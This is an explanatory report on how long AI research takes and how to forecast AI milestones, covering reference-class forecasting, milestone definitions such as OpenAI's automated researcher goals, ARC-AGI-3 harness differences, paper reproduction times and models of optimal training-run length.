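# How long AI research takes, and how to forecast when it will reach a milestone

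## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Forecasting AI research means estimating how long people will need to reach a result that nobody has reached yet. The practice is at least as old as the name "artificial intelligence". In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues asked for ten people and two months to find out how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves. They claimed only that "a significant advance can be made in one or more of these problems" if well-chosen scientists spent a summer working together.

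The condition was not met. According to McCarthy's recollections in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), the Rockefeller Foundation gave half of the $15,000 the group had asked for, in December, when most of the invited scientists already had plans for the summer of 1956. Some never came. Almost all the others came for short stays that did not all overlap, and they did no real joint work. A few projects later grew out of the meeting. Herbert Gelernter, a new physics PhD, started working on an idea of Minsky's in September 1956 and by 1959 had a program that proved geometry theorems. McCarthy began the programming language Lisp in the autumn of 1958. We can't tell whether the forecast came true, because the proposal contains no test for a "significant advance" and the group never worked together as planned.

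Forecasts about AI still suffer from both gaps, and the first part of the subject is how to close them. The rest covers how long work in machine learning (building programs that learn from data) has taken, how far off people's estimates were, and how a forecaster can use this evidence to estimate the probability that some AI capability arrives by a given year.

### Four lengths of time

The shortest unit of work that matters here is a *task*, which one skilled person finishes in minutes or hours. Researchers use tasks to measure what AI systems can do. By the end of 2025, AI agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by over 100 experts.

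A *project* is a bounded piece of work by one team, and it usually takes between a few weeks and a few years. A *research programme* is a sustained effort, by one organisation or a whole field, towards a goal that takes many projects. A project can grow into a research programme. Google's *ML project planning*, a guide for engineers, describes two teams that took several months to train a model to 90% prediction quality. Several teams then needed more than five years to bring it to 99.9%, the quality needed for use in a product.

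A field takes longest to reach its founding goal. For AI, that goal is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI). Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, and counts the search for it from 1956. Seventy years later, people disagree about whether it has been reached. A February 2026 piece in *Nature* argued for counting the best current systems as AGI. The philosopher Toby Ord, who mentions the piece in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), would set the bar somewhat higher, though he grants that the matter is debatable.

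People confuse these lengths with one another. A system that can do half-hour tasks may not be able to run a project, because a project also requires deciding which tasks are worth doing and waiting for experiments to finish. A quick first project also doesn't mean the whole programme will be quick. In Google's example, the first 90 points of quality took months and the last ten took years, so a manager who extrapolated the early progress in a straight line would have underestimated the time needed by a factor of ten or more.

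### The basic terms

One well-documented case can illustrate most of the terms this report uses. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes leading a team in the 1970s that was writing a school curriculum and textbook on decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down privately how long they would need to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Fox thought that about 40% had never finished. He could recall none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten, and he ranked Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

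A *milestone* is a result stated precisely enough that people can agree whether somebody has reached it. "A finished draft at the ministry" and "a textbook in use in schools" are different milestones. This team never reached the second, because the ministry had lost interest by the time the book was ready.

A *duration* is the calendar time from a stated start to a stated milestone. The textbook took eight years counted from the day of the estimates and roughly nine counted from the first meeting. Kahneman's account is unclear about which start Fox used for the other teams. He asked Fox how much longer they had needed from a comparable stage, which would make seven years the time remaining. But he later speaks of "six more years", which fits better if Fox had counted from the beginning.

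The other curriculum teams are the *reference class*, the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one. The *base rate* is how often, or how fast, the cases in that class succeeded. Here, six in ten teams succeeded, and they took seven to ten years. Estimating from these cases is called taking the *outside view*. The team had taken the *inside view*, which means estimating from the details of the case at hand. It used the number of chapters in the outline and the time the first two had taken. Kahneman writes that those first chapters were easier than the later ones, and that nobody could have listed in advance the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic troubles that followed.

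The distinction goes back to *Intuitive Prediction*, a report Kahneman and Tversky wrote in 1977 for the US Defense Department's research agency. They recommended asking "how long do such projects usually last?" before asking what is special about this one. This was meant to correct the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect one's own project to finish sooner than similar ones did. Planners have since turned the advice into a procedure called reference class forecasting. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association encouraged its members in 2005 to use the procedure alongside their traditional methods.

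The textbook story is weak evidence on its own. Fox gave his figures from memory, on the spot, about an unstated number of teams, and Kahneman calls the accuracy of the result a fluke. The general argument for the outside view is that past cases include the delays that no plan lists. This works only if the class of past cases is well chosen, a difficulty Kahneman and Tversky saw early. To predict the sales of a novel, a publisher could look at all hardcover novels, at books on the same topic, or at books by the same author. A wide class provides plenty of data, but its books are barely alike, and narrowing it to similar books can leave so few that the new one falls outside anything seen before.

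They thought that some questions had no useful reference class, such as when a cure for leukaemia would be found. Many AI milestones are more like the cure than the novel. As a partial remedy, they suggested comparing a different quantity. The costs of two unlike technologies are hard to compare, but it is easier to compare the percentages by which each went over budget. A research manager can do the same with the percentages by which projects overran their schedules.

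The *hazard rate* is the chance of success in the next short period, given no success so far. We can roughly calculate it from Fox's figures by supposing that 60 of 100 teams finish at an even pace between the seventh and the tenth year, and that the other 40 never finish but never formally give up.

| Years since the start | Teams still working at the start of the period | Teams that finish in it | Hazard rate |
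|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 to 8 | 100 | 20 | 20% a year |
| 8 to 9 | 80 | 20 | 25% a year |
| 9 to 10 | 60 | 20 | 33% a year |
| after 10 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, a team that has worked for nine years without success is more likely to succeed in the next year than in any earlier one. If it still hasn't succeeded after that year, it has almost no chance. Real hazard rates change less abruptly, but the example shows why years of work without success can make success in the near future either more or less likely, depending on the class.

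An *unfinished case*, which statisticians call a censored case, is one that was still running when someone collected the data, so we know only its minimum duration. Suppose a laboratory has completed two projects, in two and four years, and a third has been running for six. Leaving out the third gives an average of three years. Counting it as six years raises the average to four, which is still too low because the project isn't finished. Collections of past AI work contain many such cases, and the slow ones are the most likely to be missing because people write histories of things that worked.

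### Why a forecast needs a distribution

Research durations are skewed. A project cannot take less than zero time, but it can overrun almost without limit because a team has to keep trying approaches until one works. Google explains in its guide that machine-learning work is hard to schedule because nobody can know beforehand how many experiments the best solution will take. Adding people does not always help. In one public competition described in the guide, 350 teams raised the best prediction quality from 35% to 65% in the first few weeks. Over the next two weeks, the number of teams grew to 1,400, but the best result rose to only 68%.

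A few very long projects can raise the average duration well above what is typical. Take ten invented projects that lasted 3, 4, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 9, 16 and 60 months. The *mean* is the total divided by ten, 120 / 10 = 12 months. The *median*, the value with half the cases on either side, is 6 months. Eight of the ten projects took less time than the mean. If the longest had lasted 120 months, the mean would have risen to 18 months and the median would still have been 6.

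Somebody paying for all ten teams needs the mean, because the total bill depends on it. The median is the number to use for estimating when a particular project is more likely than not to be over. Neither shows the *spread*, which is commonly measured by the 80% interval. This interval leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of cases, and here it runs from 4 to 16 months, a factor of four.

When 40 of the 100 curriculum teams never finish, the mean duration for all the teams has no finite value. The median is still finite, but it is later. It is 8.5 years among the 60 finishers, while the fiftieth of all 100 teams finishes after 7 + 50/20 = 9.5 years. There is no finishing date for the seventieth team. A forecaster who leaves out "never" has to assign its probability to calendar years, which makes every year look more likely than it should. For AGI, Davidson sets aside an initial 10% to 20%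 for the possibility that nobody can build it, and finds that this lowers the probability of an early arrival only slightly. It matters more for distant dates.

A date forecast published as a single year leaves out nearly all of this. Ord's example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027* and is well known for arguing for early dates. Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaks in 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to after 2050. "Four years" would be a fair report of the median, but most listeners would take it to mean between three and five years.

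Ord's own distribution is wider still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the pace of science and technology. He kept that median in an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2026. He argues for a wide distribution mainly because well-informed people disagree, and nobody has good grounds for thinking their own view is the right one. This argument depends on the disagreeing experts being about equally reliable. If some of them have much better records than others, a narrower forecast could be justified, and the record can help to show whether it is.

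A distribution also lets a planner estimate how much the risk of being late reduces a project's value. Ord thinks a book needs about five years to have an effect, and he gives about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes sooner. The book therefore keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have had, whereas anyone who had rounded the forecast to "soon" would have dropped the project.

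### Who needs the forecast, and the order of the work

Laboratories use such forecasts to set targets and schedule safeguards. A date that is too early commits staff and computing power to a deadline they will miss, while one that is too late leaves the safeguards unready. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for proof can leave society exposed. Safety researchers also choose their methods based on when they expect powerful AI to arrive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), treats dates as highly uncertain but considers powerful AI plausible by 2030. It therefore favours measures that fit easily into current systems over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees that may not be ready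 in time. If powerful AI comes much later, the researchers will have accepted rougher tools to save time they did not need to save.

A forecaster first defines the start and the finish, because every later number depends on them. The forecaster then collects past durations, first for projects, training runs and releases and then for whole research programmes, and converts them into probabilities. Milestones that nobody has ever reached need a separate method. The forecaster turns to the plan only after this, estimating the time from its steps and correcting for optimism. For AI capabilities, the forecaster can also use the length of the human projects that a system can complete. All of these estimates assume some level of effort, so the forecaster adjusts them for growing staff and computing power and for AI that speeds up the research itself. The last step is to compare the result with how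 earlier forecasts of the same kind turned out.

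## Deciding what counts as the start and the finish

People who agree on every fact of a project can still disagree about when it started and finished, and so about how long it took. Kahneman's textbook took eight or nine years, depending on which start date is used. In AI research, the choice of dates can change a duration more than twentyfold.

### Choosing the start

A forecaster can count from the first idea, the first funding, the first full-time team, or the first year in which success was feasible.

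Counting from the first idea gives the longest duration, including any years in which nobody worked on the problem. It is also hard to do consistently, because historians look for the precursors of failed projects much less often than those of successful ones.

The date of funding is easy to check because it is documented, but work does not always start when funding does, as the Dartmouth group found. A grant may also pay for several goals.

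The founding of the first full-time team is closest to what most planners mean by a start, because serious effort begins then. An easy mistake is to count from the founding of the team that eventually succeeded, which leaves out the years of work by earlier teams that gave up.

Counting from the first feasible year is meant to exclude the time researchers spent waiting for something they needed. If a result needed chips that nobody could buy before 2012, the years before 2012 are little evidence of how hard the remaining work was. But people usually identify the feasible year only after somebody has succeeded, and they tend to place it shortly before the success. A forecaster therefore can't tell whether a milestone that nobody has reached is feasible yet.

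Computer Go shows how much the measured length of a research effort can depend on the chosen starting point. Albert Zobrist wrote the first program that could play a complete game of Go around 1968. In 1993 Bernd Brügmann wrote one that chose its moves by playing out many random games. In 2006 programmers combined such play-outs with a search through the tree of possible moves, and in 2012 many-layered neural networks greatly improved image recognition. DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, started a Go project around then and combined this kind of search with neural networks. In March 2016 its program, AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one.

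| Start of the count | Years to the win over Lee Sedol | One success divided by the years |
|---|---|---|
| First complete program, about 1968 | 48 | 2% a year |
| Play-outs combined with tree search, 2006 | 10 | 10% a year |
| Advance in image recognition, 2012 | 4 | 25% a year |
| DeepMind's project, about 2014 | 2 | 50% a year |

The last column is only a crude rate, but it shows how the choice changes a forecast. Somebody who asked in 1990 when a computer would beat a top player needed the 48-year count, of which 22 years had passed and 26 remained. The two-year count is for a manager who wants to know how long a strong, well-funded team might need once the methods exist. Even for that it is too optimistic, because it describes only the winner. A team at Facebook was also applying neural networks to Go in 2015 but was not the first to beat a top player.

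The start should be an event that the new case has also passed and that people could recognise when it happened. The forecaster has to use the same kind of event for every case in the reference class. When two starts are defensible, as with the "regime start-time" in Davidson's model of AGI, calculating with both is better than arguing for one.

The choice of finish matters more when the duration is shorter. AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. Choosing that match instead of the one against Lee Sedol moves the finish five months earlier, which is 1% of the 48-year count but about a fifth of the two-year count.

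### How wording moves the finish

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to automate its own research, with an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He wanted to run them on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and said "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

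Other descriptions from the same week differ. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, Altman called the dates "plausible" in the livestream and spoke of "a legitimate AI researcher". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised an intern that would significantly accelerate human research, and then a fully autonomous system that could run its own projects. Altman preferred this kind of goal to AGI, a term he thought "hugely overloaded". He wanted to build the researcher and "define what that means", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*. A research job is a narrower target than general intelligence, but the words "true" and "legitimate" don't specify how to judge whether a system has reached it.

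By June 2026 OpenAI had softened its wording. Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Built for broad benefit* that by March 2028 they "may have a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder interpreted this as a retreat from full autonomy in *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"*. The evidence for a retreat is mixed, since Altman and Pachocki still listed an automated AI researcher among their three main goals. In September OpenAI again gave March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher, this time one that "can work under human supervision".

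In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development by Anthropic's own count, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran without people. If its competitor OpenAI had the same numbers in March 2028, OpenAI could fairly claim that AI was doing a significant fraction of its research in tandem with humans, but a critic could fairly reply that OpenAI had no autonomous researcher.

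### Who judges, and by what measure

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, a number of GPUs, or how much faster human research should become, although OpenAI reported separately that its staff were writing code faster and running more experiments.

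To measure success, OpenAI had an AI agent classify its researchers' sessions with coding agents. It sorted the tasks by how long a human would probably need and left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a human four to eight hours.

That does not refute the claim, because human interns also need correcting and the definition allows for human direction. But the intervention figure covers tasks of at most one working day, so outsiders can't use it to check how much help an agent needs with a task that takes several days.

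OpenAI published newer figures that November in a follow-up with the same main title, *Research acceleration*. The follow-up estimated that between March and October 2026, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that take four to eight hours. So in the month after the deadline, agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of the longer tasks. Their success rate also varied with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

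Suppose the goal had included a success rate for unaided work on the four-to-eight-hour tasks. The rate rose by 22 percentage points in seven months, or about 3.1 points a month. At that pace, it would reach 50% after another 15 / 3.1 ≈ 5 months, in March 2027, and 80% after 45 / 3.1 ≈ 14 or 15 months, around the turn of 2028. The company would already have met a target of one in three by October 2026. These dates are illustrations, not forecasts, because success rates rarely rise in a straight line. OpenAI also warned, as Infobae noted, that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so part of the rise may not come from better models.

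A different measure could give a much earlier finish. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer plus a model from 2024. If the intern were defined as "more useful than a human assistant", this would be strong evidence of success, though the respondents worked for the company that had set the goal.

The 2028 goal is harder to judge because a researcher is supposed to have ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, the staff responsible for its initial training credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Anyone judging whether the goal had been met would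 need a rule, set in advance, for dividing credit between people and AI.

An outside organization can also judge a company's progress. Infobae, citing the outlet The Defiant, reports that METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks on a review inside Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can also be wrong, but METR had set itself no deadline, and it gave an interval so readers can see how uncertain the estimate is.

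### Two scores on one day

Even a fixed test with an outside judge can produce two finishing dates. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so players have to work out the goals and rules. Humans can solve all of them. The score compares how many actions an AI system needs with how many human players needed. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published two best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

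The difference comes from the *harness*, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it remembers. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap is large at every setting.

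| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

OpenAI had objected to the standard set-up in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record when it grew too long. Changing both settings raised the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that a test should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize wants all companies to use the same minimal interface so that their models can be compared, and thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with that interface.

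A forecast of when a product will be able to do something should use the score measured with customers' settings, while a forecast of how fast models improve should compare scores from the same harness. Many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the site's own launch coverage made this comparison. With the same harness for both models, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, or 54.9 points. The mismatched comparison gives a rise of 92.1 points, about two-thirds more.

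Whether an AI system has reached the milestone "scores 90% on ARC-AGI-3" can depend on which harness counts. Astra reached it on launch day with the Provider Adapter harness but fell 27 points short with the Standard harness. If any harness counts, the model may hardly matter. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5, an older model that had scored 30.2%, cleared every level with a harness that Nvidia built.

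The published record can also change. A draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before the launch listed Astra's score as 98.6%, but the live page later listed 99.99%. One of Astra's error rates went from 4.2% to 2% and back.

### A checklist for the milestone

Outsiders can judge a milestone if the forecaster writes down the following before the work is finished:

1. The event that starts the count, its date, and whose efforts count.
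2. The task and its size, in terms that a stranger can check. "Significant" and "true" have to go.
3. The success rate and the number of attempts.
4. The help allowed, including human interventions, the harness, tools and computing budget.
5. Who picks the tasks, and when. A developer who picks them can raise the success rate without improving the system.
6. Who judges, what data they will see, and who settles a dispute.
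7. Which document, on which date, is the official record.
8. What happens if the test never takes place. The Dartmouth proposal had no such provision.

For OpenAI's 2028 goal, a forecaster might write: "By 31 March 2028, one AI system completes at least 10 of 20 machine-learning projects, each of which would take an experienced researcher about a month. Outsiders pick the projects after the developer has frozen the system. The system receives a one-page brief and a fixed computing budget, and no human help after that. Three outside reviewers judge the results without knowing which were done by people, and the question will be decided by their published report. If the reviewers get no access by the deadline, the question is void."

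This is stricter than OpenAI's September wording, which does not rule out supervision. Someone forecasting OpenAI's version would allow a stated number of interventions per project. Twenty projects is also a small test. If the projects succeed or fail independently, a system with a true success rate of 50% would pass about 59% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass about 25% of the time.

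## How long machine-learning projects, training runs and releases take

After deciding what counts as the start and the finish, a forecaster needs the durations of past cases to compare with the new one. The shortest useful durations, from a few weeks to about two years, come from single papers, training runs and product releases. Journal decision times are easy to look up, but researchers rarely record when they had the idea for a paper.

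### From the first idea to a published paper

A brief search turned up no systematic dataset of how long machine-learning projects take. The nearest substitute is a survey by Comet, a company that sells software to machine-learning teams. In that survey, 47% of teams needed four to six months to deploy a project, and only 6% had deployed a model in under 30 days. More than two-thirds of respondents said they scrapped 40% to 80% of their experiments. Comet sells to teams that want to work faster, so it had a reason to publicise slow results. Deployment is also a different milestone from a research result, since a company can deploy a method that somebody else invented.

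*Bake off redux* (2023), a comparison of algorithms for classifying time series, includes a timeline of the project in its appendix. The researchers began in 2021, planning to write a book chapter, ran the experiments in 2022 and submitted the paper to a journal in April 2023. The journal rejected it after eight months. They then added some newer algorithms and submitted it elsewhere, and it appeared online in April 2024. The work took 16 to 28 months up to the first submission, depending on when in 2021 it began, and publication took another 12. So between 30% and 43% of the total time came after the first submission, though we can't infer what is typical from one project.

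Review times are better recorded. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that accepts submissions all year round and promises quick decisions, tells authors to expect a decision about five weeks after the third review arrives. Robertson's *How Long Do TMLR Decisions Actually Take?* (2026) collected the dates for 4,865 papers and found a median of 45 days. More than four in five decisions took longer than five weeks, and one in ten took more than 72 days. Slow decisions were hardly more likely to be rejections, with rejection rates between 27% and 31% however long the wait.

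Another 571 papers had three reviews but no decision yet. Robertson notes that these unfinished cases are disproportionately slow, so the true median is somewhat higher than 45 days. If all 571 turn out slower than the median, the middle paper of the full 5,436 is number 2,718, which is at the 56th percentile of the decided papers. Interpolating between Robertson's percentiles puts it at about 48 days. Leaving out the unfinished cases therefore changes the median only slightly, because they make up only a tenth of the total. A more serious omission is the weeks or months that authors spend waiting for reviewers, since the figures count only from the third review.

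The search found no comparable count for the big machine-learning conferences, but their deadlines also add a wait. A team that finishes at a random time of year waits an average of six months for the next deadline if it is targeting one annual conference, or two months if it would accept any of three with evenly spaced deadlines. In practice, teams plan around deadlines, so a forecast for a particular paper should start from the next deadline the team can meet.

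Many researchers avoid the wait by posting a preprint, a version of the paper that they make public before a journal or conference accepts it. *A Systematic Literature Review of Machine Learning Techniques for Observational Constraints* (2025) covers 27 machine-learning papers in cosmology, all of which had preprints. Those in one journal, JCAP, came out 2 to 11 months after the preprint, with an average of 5.3 months. A paper in another journal took six years, possibly because its authors rewrote it substantially and added the machine learning during that time. The sample is tiny and from outside the main machine-learning journals. Still, it suggests that a forecaster who wants to know when a result existed should use the preprint's date, after checking that the first version contained the result.

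Most of these figures come from before AI agents could do much of the work. In October 2026, one researcher timed the writing of a short statistical paper with an agent. It took 3 hours and 45 minutes from the first question to a complete draft, and the researcher guessed that a comparable analysis would otherwise have taken at least a working week. By that guess, the agent made the work about ten times faster, though the paper needed only public data and simple statistics. Using an agent this way doesn't shorten review, and the example is weak evidence about projects that have to wait for long experiments.

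### Repeating somebody else's result

The most careful timing of machine-learning work measures how long it takes to reproduce a published method independently. Over eight years, Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 papers without using the original researchers' code, and succeeded with 162. In *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, Raff (2021) worked out how long 90 of the successes had taken, using start dates from his reference manager and end dates from the public history of his software library.

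The median was 53.5 days and the mean 218.8 days. Most of these attempts succeeded quickly, but some took years. These are calendar times, and Raff did not work on the papers continuously, so a long duration may reflect a hard paper or other demands on his time, such as a new job.

The median also leaves out the 93 failures. Suppose that the 72 successes without dates took about as long as the 90 with dates, and that the failures would never have succeeded. Half of all 255 attempts would then have succeeded by about the 79th percentile of the successes' durations (127.5 / 162). This is roughly 200 days if the logarithms of the durations follow a bell curve that matches Raff's mean and median. Somebody starting on a new paper would therefore have even odds of success only after more than six months, although the typical success took less than two.

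Raff used survival analysis, a set of methods for durations that include unfinished cases, to study which features of a paper predict a longer time. He had no record of the time he had spent on the failures, so he guessed, treating each one as still running after 218.8 days. He got similar results when he used the median instead.

In Raff's simpler model, each feature multiplies the hazard rate by a fixed factor. Readability mattered most, with a factor of 4.46 for papers with excellent readability, 2.70 for good, 0.85 for "ok" and 0.27 for low. So if he had not yet reproduced either paper, he was about 16 times as likely on any given day to finish reproducing one with excellent readability as one with low readability (4.46 / 0.27). Raff interprets the factors as reductions in time, so that a paper with excellent readability takes 4.46 times less time to reproduce. That is exact only if the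 hazard rate stays constant during an attempt, which is unlikely when a few attempts take years.

Papers without pseudo-code (an informal, code-like outline of the algorithm) had nearly twice the baseline hazard rate, meaning they tended to be reproduced sooner, while those that listed the algorithm as steps had about half the baseline rate. A more flexible model correctly predicted which of two papers would take longer to reproduce about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In that model, longer papers were associated with shorter reproduction times, up to about 35 pages, perhaps because page limits force researchers to leave out details. Theoretical papers took longer to reproduce than empirical ones, and reproduction times had risen since 2005.

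These data all come from one person, Raff, who calls his results initial evidence. Readability is also a subjective score, and a reader who has struggled with a paper for a year may remember it as badly written. Raff admits in the acknowledgements that he "woefully underestimated" how long this analysis would take. Other researchers' reproduction times are probably skewed too. Reproduction should be easier to schedule than original research, because somebody has already shown that the method works, yet Raff's times still ranged from days to years.

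### The longest sensible training run

A *training run* is the period in which a developer's chips adjust a model's internal numbers to fit its data. A run is easier to schedule than a paper because the developer chooses the amount of computation in advance. The developer also has a reason to limit the run's length, because chips and algorithms keep improving and a competitor who starts later can overtake a run that is still going.

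Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, turned this into a model for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Suppose that a developer has a fixed budget and a fixed deadline and buys its chips on the day training begins. A run of length L has to start L years before the deadline. Suppose also that the effective compute a dollar buys, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms, grows at a continuous rate g per year. Starting L years early then means using chips and methods that are worse by a factor of exp(−gL). The run's total output is this factor multiplied by the time the chips work:

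output ∝ L · exp(−gL)

A longer run raises the first term and lowers the second. The slope of this curve, exp(−gL) · (1 − gL), is zero when gL = 1, so the best length is L = 1/g. For example, if effective compute per dollar grows at a rate of 0.5 a year, no run should last longer than two years.

How long a training run should last depends on what improves while the developer waits. Sevilla and colleagues estimated rates of 0.281 a year for chips, 0.541 for algorithms and 1.03 for the budgets developers can raise. The formula reproduces the figures in their report to within rounding.

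| What grows while the developer waits | g per year | Calculated 1/g | Report's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips only | 0.281 | 3.56 years | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | 0.822 | 1.22 years, or 14.6 months | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | 1.31 | 9.2 months | 9.1 months |
| Chips, algorithms and budgets | 1.85 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |

The headline claim that runs will probably last less than 14 to 15 months comes from the second row. That row leaves out growing budgets because a developer can spend new money on extra chips during the run, so it gains nothing by waiting for the money. But the developer may be unable to change the training method partway through, and then a bigger late budget means more money spent on old algorithms. In May 2026 Epoch added a calculation for this case, which gives 10.2 months. Epoch has kept the original headline, although the newer case is arguably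 closer to what large laboratories do.

Epoch AI later updated the growth rates, estimating that algorithms improve threefold a year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.35 a year. Converting these to continuous rates gives g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40, so the best length for a training run is 1 / 1.40 ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months, and most of that uncertainty comes from the pace of algorithmic progress.

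Epoch found that training runs lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year across 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by compute when it appeared. On that trend, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, so that growth could slow once runs reach the limit, though developers could compensate with more chips. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, in its largest training run yet.

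### Do developers behave as the model assumes?

A student in a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch and a Harvard student group tested the model on past runs. Epoch's data covered 746 runs, but only 95 were usable, mostly because the others had no recorded length. The longest run, in 2019, lasted 4,320 hours, or six months. It exceeded the strictest limit, which the student put at 5.4 months, but none of the others.

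The evidence gave less support to the model's assumptions. The average run used chips that had been on the market for two and a half years, which roughly halved the computation per dollar. Developers who were delaying their runs to get better chips would have used newer ones. Shorter runs did not use better chips than longer ones either. New chips arrive only every year or two, so a developer who delays by a few weeks usually gains nothing. A company also keeps its chips after the run, so buying many chips for a short run is cheaper than the model implies. Members of EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, said they did not plan their runs this way. The student concluded with more than 95% confidence that the model does not describe how developers had chosen the length of their runs, and suggested about six months as a rough ceiling on run length until 2030.

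Sevilla later replied with more data. Notable training runs had lengthened by about 30% a year over the previous decade, and large ones often took up to 90 days, as with Meta's Llama 3. He agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. But he still thought the model gave a convincing upper limit of about a year on a run's length.

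Both can be right, because the model can set a limit on training time without describing how developers choose it. A developer in a hurry will train for less time than one who cares only about computation per dollar, so the model's answer still works as an upper limit. Output also falls slowly as a run gets shorter or longer than the best length. When gL is one half, output is 0.5 · exp(0.5) ≈ 0.82 of the maximum, and when gL is two it is about 0.74. A run half as long as the best one loses only 18% of the computation, so a developer who wants to release early has little reason to wait.

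Epoch and the student disagree about how long runs will get. Epoch's trend line reaches 6.1 months in May 2026 (8.6 months divided by 1.4), so if the trend has held, runs have already exceeded the student's ceiling. A few published run lengths from 2026 could settle the question, but developers often keep them secret. Until then, a reasonable range for a leading laboratory's main run is three to nine months, with a ceiling of a year.

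The calendar time of a training run also includes time lost to breakdowns. Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook of the OPT model, which Meta's engineers could not train on a cluster of 128 nodes for more than a day or two at a time without interruption. A bug may also force the developer to discard a half-finished run.

### From a trained model to its release

After training a model, the developer still has to adjust its behaviour, test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards before releasing it. A forecast of when the public will be able to use a capability should include this time, but a forecast of when the capability will first exist should not, because the laboratory's own staff may be using the model months before its release.

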